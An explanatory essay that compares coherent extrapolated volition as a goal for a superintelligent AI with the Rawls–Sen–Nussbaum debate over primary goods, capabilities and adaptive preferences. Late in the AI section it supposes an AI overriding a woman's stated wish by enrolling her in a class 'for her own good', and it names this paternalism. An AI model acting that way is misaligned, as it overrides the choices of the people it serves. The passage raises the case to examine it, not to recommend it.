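# The capability critique of primary goods, adaptive preferences and value extrapolation

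## What is value extrapolation, and where does it need a measure of how people fare?

Value extrapolation is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at. People often ask for things in ignorance, haste or anger, so an AI that simply did as they asked could harm them. Under this proposal, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought better, and act on that. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a future superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human.

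Political philosophers and economists had by then spent decades on the related problem of how to tell whether one person is better off than another. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, measured people's shares by all-purpose goods, such as income and liberties. The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that people benefit to different degrees from the same goods, and proposed looking at what people can actually do and be. He and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also doubted that satisfaction was a reliable guide to how well off people are, since people who have long been deprived may come to want little. An AI that takes its goal from human wishes faces the same difficulty, because it has to start from everyone's wishes, including theirs.

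### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A, but a friend knows that the diamond is in box B. The friend might advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. But if the friend means to help, he cannot hand over box A and see no problem. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A.

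He gives several accounts of what would be wrong with handing over box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the diamond all along, and named box A only because he guessed that it was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All of these are true of Fred, but they need not all be true of everyone. If he had grown up among empty boxes and expected nothing from either one, he would feel no disappointment or regret on opening box A, though he would still have chosen B had he known. Giving him box A would then be wrong by the standard of informed choice but not by the standard of satisfaction.

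The boxes are an easy case, because learning where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of an AI, and asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he would have to face moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible versions of him would end up writing different programs. Even so, some of his present wishes already apply, since he would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

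### The four conditions

CEV applies this idea to everyone alive. In Yudkowsky's formula, the AI should act on what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

Knowing more means having the relevant facts right, as with the diamond. Thinking faster means having more time to reason and reasoning more skillfully. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

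Yudkowsky explains the condition about being the people we wished we were with an example in which Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others and that someone has to stop him, but in fact he hates Steve and has made up these reasons. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to be free of it. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so his volition does not include the murder. Growing up farther together means that the AI should not model each person as if they had done all their thinking alone. People change their minds in company, so the extrapolation has to include the arguments and influences that would have reached them.

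These conditions require very different amounts of change. Few people would object to correcting Fred's belief about the boxes. Making him the better person he wishes to be changes his character, but the direction of the change still comes from him, since his own belief about hatred and his hope to lose it count against the killing. If he had no such hope, this condition would not change his character.

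The formula also requires the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI, gives an example. If nearly everybody wants a machine not to turn them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings however much they learned, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

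### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky names three quantities to track how far an extrapolation goes wrong. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability. If the best estimate is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition on the subject has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you were denied it. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the point became obvious. At long distance, the wish would make no sense to you.

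As these quantities grow, the AI should act less, and it should lose confidence in "do this" much sooner than in "don't do that". Suppose our remote future selves would very probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would give the AI a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If the spread and muddle become too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky first includes rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts in the starting design, but later in the same paper he makes them optional features that people might choose to add.

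He offered all of CEV as a first procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or discard. According to Arbital, CEV is also far too hard a target for the first advanced AI. Researchers still explain their own proposals by contrasting them with CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as an early form of indirect normativity, in which designers give an AI a way of finding its aim instead of specifying the aim themselves. The paper does not assume, however, that human flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent endpoint.

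### Rawls's imagined choice

Rawls asked which principles a society should use to distribute rights, opportunities and wealth. His answer starts from an imagined situation, the original position, in which free and equal people choose those principles together, once and for all. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, strength or even their conception of the good, that is, what they think makes a life worth living. Since each of them might turn out to be anyone, none of them can rig the principles in their own favour. Rawls argued that people in this situation would choose equal basic rights and liberties, and would accept inequalities of wealth and authority only where these benefit everyone, the least advantaged in particular.

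The parties to this agreement want to advance their own aims but do not know what those aims are. Rawls therefore proposes a list of primary goods, which he presumed every rational person wants whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. A violinist and a farmer want different lives, but both need an income, a free choice of occupation and some assurance that other people respect what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that the parties also want to keep their abilities to form and revise a plan of life and to act justly, and that primary goods help with this too. Comparing two people then means comparing their bundles of primary goods. Because a bundle holds several things, the comparison needs an index, a rule that combines them into one ranking or number.

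### What the two procedures share and where they part

To remove bias, both procedures replace actual people with idealized ones and ask what the idealized people would choose. Yudkowsky also has an argument close to the veil of ignorance. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that Dennis should own the world. Yudkowsky asks anyone who defends Dennis what general policy they would recommend if he struck their own name from their advice before reading it. Similarly, one of the formal conditions in Rawls's theory is that principles of justice may not contain proper names.

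Rawls's parties, though, know less about themselves than any real person does, while the extrapolated Fred knows more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls chose a thick veil because people form their desires under existing laws and institutions, some of them unjust. If the parties could consult those desires, the principles they chose would carry the same injustice forward, as when a segregated society breeds racial prejudice and then counts it as a preference to satisfy. An extrapolation has no such barrier, because it begins with Fred's present mind, including his desires. In Yudkowsky's image, it has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". It can improve on parts of that mind only by using other parts, together with facts, time and the company of others.

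In another part of his theory, Rawls held that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose if they fully understood their circumstances, abilities and interests and the likely results of each plan. Philosophers call this a full-information account, meaning a theory on which a person's good is what they would want, or want for themselves, if fully informed and rational. CEV applies such an account to everyone at once and makes the result a machine's aim. Rawls used primary goods, rather than his full-information account, to compare people's shares.

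Rawls's parties need a list of goods because they have no aims to consult, whereas an extrapolation can draw on the aims of billions of people and so seems to need no list. *Position* (2026) argues for a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules beneath whatever else an AI pursues. It calls CEV "volitional all the way down" and likens its own floor to Rawls's primary goods, since both are useful for almost any end. The description of CEV is fair, because the procedure appeals to what people would want at every step, including the step that decides how to extrapolate. It is less clear that an extrapolation can rely on wants alone.

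### Satisfaction, goods and capabilities

A metric is what one counts when comparing people's situations. Rawls's metric is primary goods. An older one is satisfaction, and welfarism is the view that nothing else matters. Sen defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it, whether "utility" means pleasure or the fulfilment of desire. Suppose two tenants are equally contented, but one has a warm flat and the other has a freezing one that he has got used to. A welfarist has no reason to think either is worse off. Sen wants facts such as cold, hunger and oppression to count alongside contentment, which means rejecting welfarism.

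His own metric uses the ideas of functionings and capabilities. A functioning is something a person is or does, such as voting. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has every legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. A neighbour who has a car but stays at home on election day has the capability without the functioning.

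Conversion factors are features of a person or setting that affect how far goods become capabilities. A bicycle gives plenty of mobility to someone who learned to ride, but very little to someone who never did. It gives everyone less mobility where the roads are bad, and gives women none where custom forbids them to cycle.

An adaptive preference is one that a person's limited options have shaped. For example, a woman in a town with no evening buses stops thinking about an evening class across the valley, and after some years she says, truthfully, that it does not interest her. Many such changes are harmless. Most people who once hoped to be astronauts are no worse off for giving up that hope. Accounts of adaptive preferences differ on what makes some of them suspect.

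### Where an extrapolation may need a metric

Before extrapolation can improve anyone's wishes, someone has to decide which attitudes to include. CEV leaves that decision to the person whose wishes are being extrapolated. Yudkowsky puts the question "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" before the question of what Fred's volition wants. That works well for a desire Fred has and dislikes, such as his hatred of Steve. It works less well for the woman without a bus, who no longer has a wish for the class that she could include or leave out. More knowledge might bring the wish back, but to suspect that it is missing, one has to look at something besides her desires, such as what she is able to do in the evenings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a related worry about AI systems that help form the preferences they serve. If an AI aims only to satisfy expressed preferences,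 their satisfaction will look the same whether the AI has respected people's agency or shaped what they want.

People's wishes also conflict, and CEV weighs them by strength as well as by number. In Arbital's example, two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind. You look for a juice that both would like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second is lukewarm about. This means comparing the two people's likings on a common scale. A rough guess is good enough for juice, but in schooling or medical care the choice of scale can determine who gets what, because a person who has learned to expect little may have only a faint wish for something that would change her life.

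Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person, look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acts. He is unsure whether a sound design would need one. He warns that shock would be a bad test, since many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by the end of slavery. The Judge therefore needs some other standard. A population whose wants had shrunk to fit its circumstances would pass if she used a welfarist metric and asked whether people were content, but it might fail if she used capabilities and asked whether they could feed themselves, move about and take part in public life.

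Yudkowsky would resist writing either standard into the machine at the start. He says that if he set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong. That is a good reason to be cautious about any particular list, but the Judge still has to look for something.

### The two questions

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem of deciding what an AI's target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. Choosing a metric, which determines what an extrapolation should count, is part of the normative problem. With a perfect model of every human mind, an AI could predict how strongly each person would want each thing, but this would not settle whether strength of wanting is the right thing to compare. Counting capabilities instead may lean towards perfectionism, the view that some things are good for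 people whether or not they want them, and that people or states should promote these things. A council that builds a library nobody asked for, because reading is good for people, acts on a mild form of this view.

The other question is whether discovering that a wish is adaptive gives anyone, human or machine, permission to override it. Suppose an AI concludes, correctly, that the woman in the town without evening buses would want the class if she had lived with wider options. It could arrange a bus or tell her what the class is like. It could also enrol her against her stated wish, but that would be paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Yudkowsky thought that between human beings, a friend's disagreement is final once the friend has heard the argument, though he expected different precautions to apply to a superintelligence.

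## What did Sen and Nussbaum find wrong with primary goods, and how did Rawls reply?

Sen gave the dispute over what to count its present form in a lecture at Stanford University in May 1979. He asked what egalitarians want people to have equal amounts of. He examined three rules: maximizing the sum of utility, equalizing each person's total utility, and Rawls's rule, which is based on primary goods. He usually tested a rule by working out what it would require in a particular case and asking whether we could accept the result. He returned most often to the case of a disabled man.

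### The disabled man under three rules

Suppose you divide a fixed sum of money between two people, each of whom gets less satisfaction from every extra pound than from the one before. A utilitarian picks the division with the highest total satisfaction. At that division, one more pound would add the same satisfaction whichever person received it, since otherwise you could raise the total by moving a pound from one to the other. If both people get the same satisfaction from the same income, this division is equal. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the utilitarian aims to maximise total satisfaction and reaches equality only when people happen to be alike.

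If one of the two is a disabled man who gets half as much satisfaction as his neighbour from any given income, maximising their total satisfaction can leave him with less income as well. In an invented example, there is £100 to divide. The neighbour's satisfaction is twice the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is the square root of his. The total is highest when the disabled man gets £20 and the neighbour gets £80.

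Sen accepts that some disabled people would gain more than others from an extra pound, for example if it bought equipment they badly needed, and that a utilitarian would then favour them. He argues only that the utilitarian rule doesn't guarantee this. A utilitarian could also escape the example by declaring that a pound for the disabled man produces more utility because it matters more morally. But "utility" would then no longer describe how satisfied anyone is, and the utilitarian would have assumed the moral conclusion when assigning the numbers.

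The second rule equalizes total utility. When full equality is impossible, its usual form, leximin, puts the worst-off person first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. With the same figures, the disabled man gets £80 and his neighbour £20, which leaves them equally satisfied. Sen objects to this rule too, though it does help the disabled man. It ignores the size of gains and losses, so it ranks satisfactions of 3 and 2 above 10 and 1. It also ignores how many people are affected, and would put a small gain for the one worst-off person above the interests of a billion others.

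Sen then supposes that the man, who still cannot move about, is as contented as anybody else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, or because he expects little and is delighted by a rainbow, or because his religion promises him a reward after death. In the figures, this adds about 7 to his satisfaction at every level of income. He and his neighbour are now equally satisfied with £50 each, so a rule that equalizes satisfaction no longer gives him anything extra. The utilitarian still gives him £20, because his cheerfulness doesn't change how much satisfaction he gets from one more pound.

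The third rule is the difference principle, Rawls's requirement that inequalities of wealth benefit the least advantaged. It measures advantage by primary goods, so neither the disabled man's satisfaction nor his disability affects his share, which is £50 when the sum to be divided is fixed.

| Rule | Disabled man's share of £100 | His share once he is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | £20 | £20 |
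| Equal total utility | £80 | £50 |
| Difference principle | £50 | £50 |

Rawls had argued that the theory should leave such people out at first, because hard cases can distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thought the problem extended beyond them. People need different amounts depending on their health, the climate, their work and their body size, since a large person needs more food and cloth.

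### Fetishism and the missing capabilities

Sen thought these cases pointed to a fault in the metric itself, which he called "fetishism". He argued that Rawls treats goods as if they were themselves the advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and persons. Utilitarians avoid this mistake because they value income only for the happiness or satisfaction it brings. But they consider only people's mental reactions to what they have, so they can overlook the disadvantage of the cheerful disabled man.

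Sen argued that even a theory combining the three rules would give the cheerful man no claim to help, because he has none under any of them. Helping him is expensive and would add little satisfaction per pound, so he has no claim at the margin. He has no claim on the ground of low total utility, because he is contented, or on the ground of primary goods, because he has the same goods as everyone else. If we still think he should have help in moving about, our reason must be something that none of the rules counts. Sen proposed that it was a lack of "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, be clothed and sheltered, and take part in the life of the community.

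Sen argues by elimination, and his argument depends on the reader agreeing that a contented man who cannot move about has a claim to help. Someone who thinks the man's contentment removes that claim can reject the argument. But most people think he still has a claim, and Sen needs only that judgement to show that the three rules leave something out. He says his objection to the rules would stand even if basic capabilities were the wrong way to fix the problem.

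Sen presented his focus on capabilities as an extension of Rawls's approach. Rawls lists income because of what people can do with it, and the social bases of self-respect because they support self-respect. If people were all very similar, it would hardly matter whether one counted the goods or what the goods did for them. Sen also found it hard to justify Rawls's metric giving no weight to happiness, though he accepted that happiness is an incomplete guide to what people need.

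### Equal incomes, unequal journeys

People with equal goods can have unequal capabilities. Suppose Ruth and Omar live in the same city, and each earns £1,500 a month and sets aside £150 of it for transport. Ruth takes the bus at £3 a trip, so she can make 50 trips. Omar uses a wheelchair, and because the buses have no ramps, he has to take an adapted taxi at £15 a trip, so he can make only 10.

To make 50 trips Omar would need £750, which is £600 more than Ruth spends. If the city paid him the extra £600, anyone comparing their incomes would conclude that he was much better off than she was, when he had only caught up. The city could instead fit ramps to the buses. He could then make 50 trips for £150, but anyone comparing their incomes would see no change.

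In *Sen's Capability Critique*, Christopher Lowry (2018) follows Ingrid Robeyns in sorting conversion factors into three kinds. Some are personal, like Omar's need for a wheelchair and the money he spends on it. Others are environmental, like a bus without a ramp, or social, like the attitude of a driver who would rather not stop for him. Lowry's example is a basketball league that costs $60 to join and plays in a building with steps. A wheelchair user with $60 still cannot play, and another $60 would not help. A society could pay for medical treatment or devices that let him run, if these exist. It could also make the building accessible, start a wheelchair league and buy the special chairs, or encourage other people to play in it. Most of these measures change his surroundings and not his income, so measuring only his income will not show which of them he needs.

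### Nussbaum's list and the people outside the contract

Sen left it to each society to decide which capabilities mattered most. Nussbaum wanted a definite set that a constitution could guarantee. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) she set out ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, or being able to plan one's own life; affiliation with other people; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings.

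Nussbaum attached a threshold to each capability on her list. A society owes every citizen at least that much of each one, and it cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. If Omar cannot get into the hall where the council meets, his city has failed him on political control, and a larger allowance would not fix that. The theory requires that nobody fall below the thresholds, but it leaves open how much inequality is acceptable among people above them.

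Nussbaum also criticized Rawls's use of a social contract. Rawls's parties settle the terms of a society in which they all cooperate and all benefit. She argued that this treats the people who draw up the principles as the same people the principles are for. Someone with a severe cognitive impairment cannot help draw them up and may never contribute to the economy. If the principles are terms among contributors, the contributors consider that person's claims only after settling the basic structure of their society. Nussbaum also objected that Rawls's list of primary goods does not mention care. Everyone is wholly dependent as an infant, and many people are again in old age. Those who look after them, mostly women, give up income and time to do it.

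Replacing primary goods with capabilities would answer Sen's complaint, but it would not by itself answer this one. People who cooperate for mutual advantage could agree to compare one another by capabilities and still leave out anyone they did not expect to cooperate with. A defender of Rawls might thicken the veil of ignorance so that the parties did not know whether they had a severe impairment. They would then have reason to protect people who do. But this would mean giving up the idea that justice holds among people who all contribute, which Rawls never did.

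### Normal needs and later legislation

Rawls began his reply in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982) by setting aside the "difficult problem" of special health and medical needs and assuming that all citizens have physical and mental capacities within a normal range. He did so because he thought the first question of justice concerns the relations between people who are active, cooperating members of society over a whole life. Legislators could deal with ordinary illness later, when they knew how often people fell ill or had accidents, and if that worked, the theory might be extended to the hard cases. If it did not work even for ordinary illness, he added, "the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned". In a footnote, he went further and suggested that for special medical needs, Sen's basic capabilities may prove "an essential complement" to primary goods. This grants Sen most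 of what he asked for in the case of the disabled man.

In a later, fuller reply, Rawls denied that his metric ignored capabilities, since he had drawn up the list of primary goods by asking what people need to exercise two of them, acting justly and forming a plan of life. He also argued that the metric was more flexible than Sen allowed. Income, in his sense, includes public services such as health care, and the index measures what people can expect over a whole life rather than what they have in a given month. Suppose two women have the same entitlement to treatment, but one needs a £40,000 operation and the other never sees a doctor. Their shares are equal because each was covered against the same risks. Rawls thought legislators should extend this cover until further spending would lower the overall prospects of the least advantaged.

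This is a good reply to the objection that Rawls would give a sick person and a healthy person the same cash and nothing more. It works best for misfortunes that might befall anyone, and less well for a person who has had a serious impairment since birth, because the risk has already turned out badly for her and equal expectations no longer describe her position. Rawls also tied the urgency of treatment to restoring people as cooperating members of society, a standard some people will never reach even with treatment. He said we obviously have duties to them, but did not work out what these duties were or how much weight they had against other claims.

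Lowry gives the most exact account of where Rawls's reply holds. Rawls wanted everyone to have the same formal political rights, but he also wanted people of similar talent and commitment to have similar prospects in politics, whatever their wealth. To check this, a government would have to record who votes, stands for office and wins, and look for patterns by wealth, sex or race. Rawls's rule on equal opportunity would lead it to collect similar facts about school and work. In Lowry's view, a government that does this is already comparing what people can do and be, so Rawls and Sen hardly differ on politics, education and jobs.

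They do differ about life outside work, school and politics. Rawls takes income as sufficient evidence of how much people's freedom in that part of life is worth to them. Lowry imagines someone who can walk but not run, and a treatment that would let her run. Because nobody needs to run to study, hold a job or vote, a government that followed Rawls would have no reason to pay for the treatment. It could require a café to have a ramp because people work or hold political meetings there, but not because they see their friends there. Nussbaum's list includes play, so she can count running and seeing friends directly.

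Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health whom Rawls cited with approval, tried to close this gap by widening the idea of opportunity to cover the range of life plans that reasonable people in a society might follow. Lowry doubts that this solves Rawls's problem. If an evening in the café belongs in that range because it is good for people, then the range is just a set of capabilities. If it belongs there only because people make useful contacts over coffee, then Rawls still doesn't count the part of its value that has nothing to do with careers or politics.

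Rawls left the gap open because a government that ranks pastimes has to rely on some view of what makes a life good, and that will probably be the view of the largest or most powerful group. Lowry, in *Beyond Equality of What*, argues that liberals cannot answer Sen adequately while remaining neutral between ways of life in the usual sense. His later paper proposes a compromise in which society keeps income as its general measure and uses a list of valuable social and personal activities only to remove obstacles that come with disability. Citizens could then support ramps and sit-skis at a ski resort but oppose a subsidy for skiers in general. Lowry admits that this is a limited form of perfectionism. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, is more hopeful about Nussbaum's version. Nussbaum offers capabilities as something that people with different views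 of life could all endorse, and Brooks argues that this overcomes Rawls's objections to Sen.

### Responsibility and public checks

Rawls also replied with an example of two people, one satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and the other miserable without fine wine and exotic dishes. If justice meant equal satisfaction, the second would be entitled to a larger income. Rawls thought this unfair to people with modest tastes, who have presumably adjusted their wants to the income they could expect. He argued that citizens help to form their desires and can revise them, so each should take responsibility for living within a fair share.

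The argument is strong against a rule that equalizes satisfaction, and Sen himself saw it as a merit of primary goods that they give no extra to people with expensive tastes. But it does not work against Sen's own proposal. Omar did not cultivate his need for ramps as someone might cultivate a taste for champagne, and he cannot lose it by revising his aims. Capabilities make this distinction easier to draw, because both Omar and the gourmet can say that an ordinary income leaves them frustrated, but only Omar is unable to get across town.

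Rawls also wanted a metric that citizens could apply in public and check for themselves. Anyone can find out whether the law protects freedom of conscience, and it is possible in principle to establish what people earn. Nobody can directly observe how satisfied a stranger is, and capabilities raise a similar difficulty. If Omar spent the evening at home, an official would have to know whether he was unable to go out or preferred to stay in. Rawls concluded that a scientific measure of the full range of people's capabilities was impossible in practice, if not also in theory.

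That may be true of the full range of capabilities, but it is much less convincing for the basic ones Sen had in mind in 1979. Counting buses with ramps is no harder than finding out what people earn. Lowry also describes how to infer capabilities from what people actually do. If many people in a city use the buses but wheelchair users hardly ever do, something is probably stopping them, and the government should find out what. No official has to learn why Omar stayed at home on a particular evening. The demand for public checks is therefore a good reason to keep the list of capabilities short, but not to compare incomes alone.

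### Williams, Cohen and Pogge

Sen later described capabilities as a kind of freedom and primary goods as mere means to it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing one of Sen's books in the London Review of Books, pointed out that freedom is itself one of Rawls's primary goods, so the charge of counting only means hardly applies to it. He added that Rawls's description of primary goods as useful for many purposes does not fit freedom very neatly either. This partly answers the charge of fetishism, because someone who values freedom of worship for its own sake is not mistaking a means for an end. But the charge still holds for income and wealth, which are what the difference principle mostly distributes in practice. According to *Amartya Sen*, an overview of his work, Sen came to agree that personal liberty and fair procedures matter to justice in ways that capabilities do not fully cover.

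Williams also doubted that "lack of freedom" was always the right name for what is wrong. Malaria does narrow people's choices, but that is hardly the most obvious harm it does. Being able to walk also differs from being free to walk where one likes without police interference, and using the word "freedom" for both can obscure the difference. He also noted that almost any metric will show that people suffering from hunger or disease are badly off. That is fair, but it doesn't refute Sen's main example, the contented man who cannot move about, because the metrics do disagree in his case.

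G. A. Cohen (1990), in *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities*, criticized both Rawls and Sen. He thought Sen had run two ideas together. In his lecture, Sen sometimes faulted the other metrics for missing what goods do to people, and sometimes for missing what people are able to do. For example, when a parent feeds a baby, the food nourishes it, but the baby has not used an ability or taken up an opportunity. The nourishment is also distinct from both the food and any pleasure the baby takes in eating. Cohen coined the word "midfare" for the states that goods produce in people, since they lie midway between the goods and the satisfaction people get from them.

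Cohen's objection counts against using "capability" for everything important that lies between goods and satisfaction, but it doesn't weaken the case against primary goods, because he agrees that something important lies there. One way to meet the objection is to use both of Sen's terms, functioning and capability. Lowry notes that Sen says people "achieve" a functioning even when somebody else brings it about, so a well-fed baby has the functioning of being nourished. For babies, and for some of the severely impaired people Nussbaum had in mind, it makes sense to ask how they are actually faring, and for most adults to ask what they have a real chance to do.

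The most determined defence of resources came from Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He argued that a careful resource theorist can also condemn many of the wrongs that capability theorists describe. Ruth and Omar both pay taxes for the buses but only Ruth can board one, so we can see that the city has shared out a public resource unfairly without measuring Omar's capabilities. Pogge also objected on moral grounds that if justice requires society to compensate people because they convert goods badly, officials must rank some citizens as having worse natural endowments than others. A resource theorist can treat the same differences as mere variety, like differences in eye colour or taste.

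Pogge's first argument is right about the buses, and probably about many other obstacles that people have built. But Omar might also have chronic pain that would tire him out even in a perfectly fair city. A resource theorist must then say either that he has no further claim of justice or that he should have more resources because of what he can and cannot do, and the second answer relies on capabilities again. The worry about ranking people is serious, though it depends a good deal on how officials act. Recording that a bus excludes wheelchair users insults nobody, but making Omar prove his inferiority to get an allowance might well insult him.

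Maffettone, who takes Rawls's side, argues that Sen's later, broader attack on Rawls's concern with institutions still depends on the old claim that primary goods are a flawed basis for justice. If so, the dispute about institutions also depends on how far that claim holds. Rawls's replies defend primary goods fairly well for politics, work and ordinary illness, but not for lifelong impairment or for what people can do in their own time.

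### What contentment cannot change

Adapted wishes cannot distort a comparison of primary goods, a strength that the case of Omar does not show. Rawls says plainly that a person's share is not meant to measure psychological well-being, and that a desire, however strong, does not by itself give anyone a claim. Suppose a seamstress on £300 a month has learned to want nothing more, while a landlord's son on £3,000 feels poor. A welfarist who asked them both how satisfied they were might conclude that the son needed help. Someone comparing their primary goods would not consider their wishes, and so would see the same gap in income before and after the seamstress lost hope.

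So Sen's and Nussbaum's doubts about contentment count much more against welfarism, and against any method that relies on people's wishes, than against Rawls. He even asks people to adapt. Under his division of responsibility, society secures fair shares and citizens then fit their aims to what they can expect, which he thinks is reasonable to ask of people whose shares are fair. The seamstress has also adapted, but to a share that may be very unfair, and an observer could not tell from her present wishes whether the share she adapted to was fair.

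The two parts of the capability critique are therefore in tension. The argument about conversion is a reason to look past the goods to the particular person who has them, because £150 does so much less for Omar than for Ruth. The argument about contentment is a reason not to rely on how that person feels about her situation. Capabilities are supposed to meet both demands, since whether someone can get across town depends on who she is but not on her mood. But we also have to decide which capabilities matter most, and in 1979 Sen expected this to be settled partly by broadly shared preferences and partly by a society's conventions. In a town where women have long stopped expecting to go out in the evening, both may give evening travel very little weight.

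## What makes a preference adaptive?

Even if the women in that town lost interest in evening travel because there were no buses, that alone does not show that anything is wrong with what they want now. Many such adjustments are harmless, so anyone who treats some adaptive preferences as suspect has to explain what is wrong with those in particular.

Philosophers have tried to define adaptive preferences in two ways. On a process account, the fault lies in how the person came to have the preference, so applying the account requires knowing the preference's history. On a content account, the fault lies in what the person has come to accept, so applying it requires a standard of what is good for people or what they have a right to.

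### Elster and the fox

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, introduced the term "adaptive preference" and gave the best-known process account. *Sour Grapes* (Elster 1982) begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

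Elster thought Rawls had not fully escaped this problem either, because ranking bundles of primary goods means consulting people's preferences, which may have adapted.

Elster's explanation is that wanting many things you cannot have is painful, and the mind relieves the pain by changing the wants. The person neither chooses the change nor notices it. Elster distinguishes this from several similar processes. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, in which case he should still prefer it after moving back. If his preference changes each time he moves, he has only got used to wherever he is. If a couple marries partly to stop themselves from leaving each other on a whim, their preference has caused the restriction instead of resulting from it. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster thinks the subjects adapt mainly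 for their own relief, and he treats deliberate manipulation as a different wrong. Wishful thinking changes what people believe about their situation. A man who misses a promotion and decides that his superiors fear his ability is thinking wishfully, but if he decides that the top job isn't worth having, his preference has adapted.

Elster found it harder to distinguish adaptation from character planning, in which someone who notices her frustration deliberately trains herself to want what she can get, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. She may end up with the same wants as someone who adapted without noticing. Elster suggests that planners usually come to think better of what they can have, while people who adapt come to think worse of what they can't have, often more than they need to.

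Since we can rarely watch a preference form, Elster also looked for outward signs. If you want to do something and know you are free to do it or not, necessity has not shaped the want. If you want many things that are out of reach, your wants have probably not shrunk to fit your options. He also tentatively proposed that if you strictly prefer x to y with one set of options, you should not strictly prefer y to x with another. The fox may lose interest in the grapes he can't reach, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he should not start preferring strawberries.

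In one of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and prison, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have credited him with true Stoic self-mastery. A reversal does not always show that a preference is adaptive, though, because people also reverse their preferences for good reasons when they learn something new.

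Elster's main example against utilitarianism is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, using invented figures, that villagers get a satisfaction of 10 from village life and would get 6 from life in a factory town. After they move to the town, their wants grow. They now get 7 from the town and would get only 3 from the village, but they can imagine a richer town that would give them 12. They don't want to go back, yet they are less satisfied than before they left.

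A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to conclude that the move made things worse, because 7 is less than 10. One who uses only rankings has no answer, because people preferred the village before they moved and prefer the town now. Elster rejected both results. He thought the townspeople no longer had adaptive preferences, and that a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction. His argument depends on autonomy, but he admitted that he could not define it.

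### Colburn's hidden explanations

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) tries to define adaptive preferences. Elster's 1983 book had treated autonomous desires as those that remain after we set aside the desires produced by faulty processes. Colburn points out that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can tell which processes are faulty. He also denies that a process is faulty simply because we are unaware of it, since hunger and tiredness give us desires that we did not consciously form, and we don't think those desires are any worse for that.

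Another suggestion is that people's desires are autonomous when they match what those people want to want. Colburn objects with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who grew up believing that she should obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were free of this disobedient desire. Her wish to be obedient may itself be adaptive, if her society has nothing to offer an independent woman. It would be odd to call her more autonomous for suppressing her dislike of washing dishes.

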